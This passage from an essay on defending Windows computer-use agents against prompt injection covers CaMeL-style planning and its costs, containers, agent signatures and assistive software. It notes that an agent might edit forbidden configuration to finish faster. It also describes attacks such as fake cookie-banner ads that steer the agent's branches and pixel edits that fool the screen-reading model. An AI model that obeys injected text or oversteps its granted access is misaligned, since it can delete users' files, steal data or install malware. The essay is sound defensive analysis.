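Foerster and colleagues summarise the last row by saying that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. This figure applies only if somebody can pick out the successful attempt among five. On a real computer a failed attempt may already have sent an email or changed a file, so 28% is the better guide to what a user would get. The loss is probably a little smaller than 28% suggests, because even an undefended agent would not solve all the same tasks again. On the other hand, the researchers limited the undefended Claude to 15 steps per task to save time and money, and it scored 37.7% on the whole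 benchmark, against a published 58.1% with 50 steps.

They also report that the defence improved the small model's score by up to 19%, from 24.4% to 29.0% of the whole benchmark. The 29.0% figure allows three attempts. With one attempt, the defended model solves about 22% of the whole benchmark, slightly less than without the defence.

Better planning models should reduce the loss in performance. The three agents in the table all completed 65% to 68% of the same 60 tasks within five attempts, so the planner mattered much more than the model that read the screen. Of nine planners tested on a smaller set, GPT-5 did best, completing 12 of 17 tasks. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

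The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) as the undefended agent. The FIDES version solved about as many tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it resends the whole history to the planner at every step.

#### Steering between branches

The separation prevents untrusted text from adding an action to the plan, but an attacker can still influence which of the planned branches the interpreter takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

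In their example, the attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner. Nearly every web plan has a step for closing cookie banners, so the reading model finds the fake one and the agent clicks it, which opens a website the attacker controls. The attack worked when the agent had no further protection. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code exposed the fake in some types of advertisement but not in others. A second model that checked the first one's answers struggled to tell fake banners from real ones unless it also rejected many harmless pages. Another attack changed the pixels of an advertisement so that the reading model gave plausible but wrong coordinates, and it got past all their checks.

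The researchers assumed a strong attacker, who knows the user's task and can roughly predict the plan, and tested only browser tasks. They expect a specific harm, such as a bank transfer, to be harder to cause, since the attacker would have to mislead the reading model several times in a coordinated way. Alice's request is easier to exploit. If the plan is to download and run an installer, the attacker may only need to send the agent to the wrong website.

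Systems in which one agent delegates work to others have the same weakness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a version of CaMeL that keeps untrusted data out of the instructions agents pass to each other, but the data can still determine which of two planned requests a parent agent sends.

### Letting programs refuse agents

For agents, the counterpart of UIPI's message filter would be a setting that lets a program's developer or user choose whether agents may operate the program, read its windows but not type in them, or do neither. A terminal set to block agents would protect Alice's folder from the stranger's command.

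The message filter works because Windows can check each sender's integrity level, but Windows has no similar label for agents. It treats Cua Driver and any script that sends clicks as ordinary programs, so a program could block only agents that identified themselves.

Microsoft would also have to decide whether existing programs accept agents by default, since their developers never considered the question. If they accepted agents, most software would have no protection for years. If they refused, agents would be of little use at first, and any automated testing tool that Windows counted as an agent would stop working. Microsoft could make refusal the default between integrity levels because few ordinary programs needed to operate elevated ones, but operating ordinary programs is the main purpose of a computer-use agent.

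The permission lists in Codex and Claude don't have to identify the agent, because each vendor knows which agent it is restricting. They also need no cooperation from the terminal's developer. But a rule in the terminal would apply to every agent that Windows could recognise, whoever made it. With a permission list, the user can usually decide, whereas a developer could refuse agents for commercial reasons even if the user wanted help with the program.

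Neither kind of rule distinguishes Alice's requests from the stranger's. If Alice lets the agent use her terminal, it can run the stranger's command as well as hers. If she doesn't, the agent may still be able to delete the folder in File Explorer, so the rule would have to cover every program that can do the same damage.

### Giving the agent its own session and account

Windows Vista moved users out of the session where services run. Microsoft has since taken a similar approach to agents by moving the agent out of the user's session.

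Agent workspace, which Microsoft announced for Windows 11 in October 2025, gives an agent a separate Windows session with its own desktop, so it can operate programs while the user keeps working. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) says that each agent gets a standard account, without administrator rights. The feature is off by default, and when an administrator turns it on, it applies to everyone who uses the machine. Microsoft's support page, last updated in December 2025, describes it as an experimental preview for Windows Insider testers. An agent in the workspace can use any program installed for all users. It can also ask to read and change files in the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. In later preview builds, the user can always allow this, refuse it or decide each time, but the choice covers all six folders together. Microsoft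 warns that malicious text in a document or a program's interface can still override the agent's instructions and lead it to steal data or install malware.

If Alice's agent worked in such a workspace, it would open the terminal in its own session, and the stranger's command would run under the agent's account. Windows would refuse to delete a folder the account had no permission to change. If the folder were in Documents and Alice had granted access, the command would still delete it. The agent also couldn't type into the programs on Alice's own desktop. Its browser shouldn't be signed in to her email or bank unless she had signed in there herself.

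The main drawback is that the agent can't help with whatever Alice already has open, such as a half-finished form. Close and colleagues' objection that people want all their windows on one screen matters less for an agent, because the user doesn't need to see its windows all the time.

A newer Microsoft system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), became generally available on 7 October 2026, according to Exame. Developers and administrators list what an agent may use, such as files and network addresses, and Windows enforces the list. Microsoft argues in its release announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, that "an agent cannot be its own security authority." Its example is a coding agent that may change a website's files but only read the production server's configuration. The container is designed to stop the agent from editing the configuration, even if the model decides that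 doing so is the quickest way to finish.

The same mechanism would protect Alice if her list allowed changes only to the new program's folder. Windows would refuse the deletion even if the stranger had deceived the model. But the list would not protect the permitted folder itself, so a command that put malware there would go through.

Writing a good list takes work, since an agent stops when it needs something the list omits. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes two modes that help. One blocks forbidden operations and records them. The other records them but lets them through, so the list doesn't protect a developer who leaves this mode on.

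MXC's lightest containers isolate a single process, which suits running generated code better than operating a graphical interface. Its session containers have their own account, desktop and clipboard. The separate clipboard would close a channel that UIPI leaves open. It is unclear how well session containers currently support computer-use agents. In June, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) stated that the first release would support only non-interactive sessions, but Clubic wrote in October that agents can interact with applications in them.

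It is also unclear whether Microsoft treats MXC as a security boundary. In Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check*, the analyst Mitch Ashley said that containment in the preview was not yet a security boundary. The answer affects how much users can rely on MXC, as it did with UAC.

### Trusting signed agents

Any barrier that restricts agents will create demand for exemptions. For example, an agent that helps an administrator needs to operate elevated programs, and Power Automate's UI Access mode already meets a similar need. A natural rule would exempt agents made by known publishers. Microsoft requires agents on Windows to carry a signature from a trusted source, and it can revoke that signature.

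Signatures can still keep out a malicious program that pretends to be a well-known agent, and they let Microsoft block a version that turns out to be dangerous. They also let Windows recognise agents, and programs would need that in order to refuse them.

But a signature covers the program's file, and an agent's behaviour depends on what it reads after it starts. Alice's agent could have a valid signature when it deletes her folder. The attacks on the On-Screen Keyboard and Quick Assist also got past valid signatures, but they used errors that Microsoft could fix. An agent that follows text from outside has the same weakness even without such errors, so an exemption based on a signature would give the stranger more power.

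The stricter rule for app packages that ask for UI Access could be a better model. According to Google Project Zero, installing one requires administrator rights, so somebody has to approve the exemption. The same rule for agents would stop a user from unknowingly installing an exempt agent, but the administrator would be approving the agent before knowing which web pages it would read.

An exemption can also undo other protection, as in the attack where a program kept its UI Access flag after moving into a sandbox at Low integrity. If Windows exempted agents, it would have to remove the exemption from any agent in a container.

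### Keeping assistive software working

A screen reader and a computer-use agent look much alike to Windows, because both operate other programs. A barrier that treated this behaviour as suspicious would lock out people who can't use a computer without assistive software.

Nearly all the measures above could do this if Windows applied them based on a program's behaviour. A terminal that discarded injected keystrokes would reject input from dictation software and on-screen keyboards. Under the low-water-mark rule, a screen reader would drop to Low as soon as it read a web page aloud, and a blind user could no longer use it to press buttons in an email program. Moving the screen reader to another session would be worse, because it exists to operate the windows on the user's own desktop.

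The screen reader is safer because a person decides what it does. It reads the stranger's comment aloud, and the user then chooses whether to type the command. With an agent, the comment can determine the command directly. The useful distinction is therefore whether outside text can choose the next action. Windows can't determine this from the calls a program makes, so either the agent's own software would have to enforce the distinction, as CaMeL does, or Windows would have to limit the damage, as MXC does.

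A fixed list of exempt assistive products would be simpler, but it would exclude small developers, new kinds of aid, and people who use an agent as their assistive software. Someone who can't control a mouse might ask an agent to fill in a form that is already open, which an agent confined to a separate session could not do. They would need an agent on their own desktop with permission to operate the window they had chosen. That permission could be granted without the High integrity level that let code in UI Access programs take over other programs.
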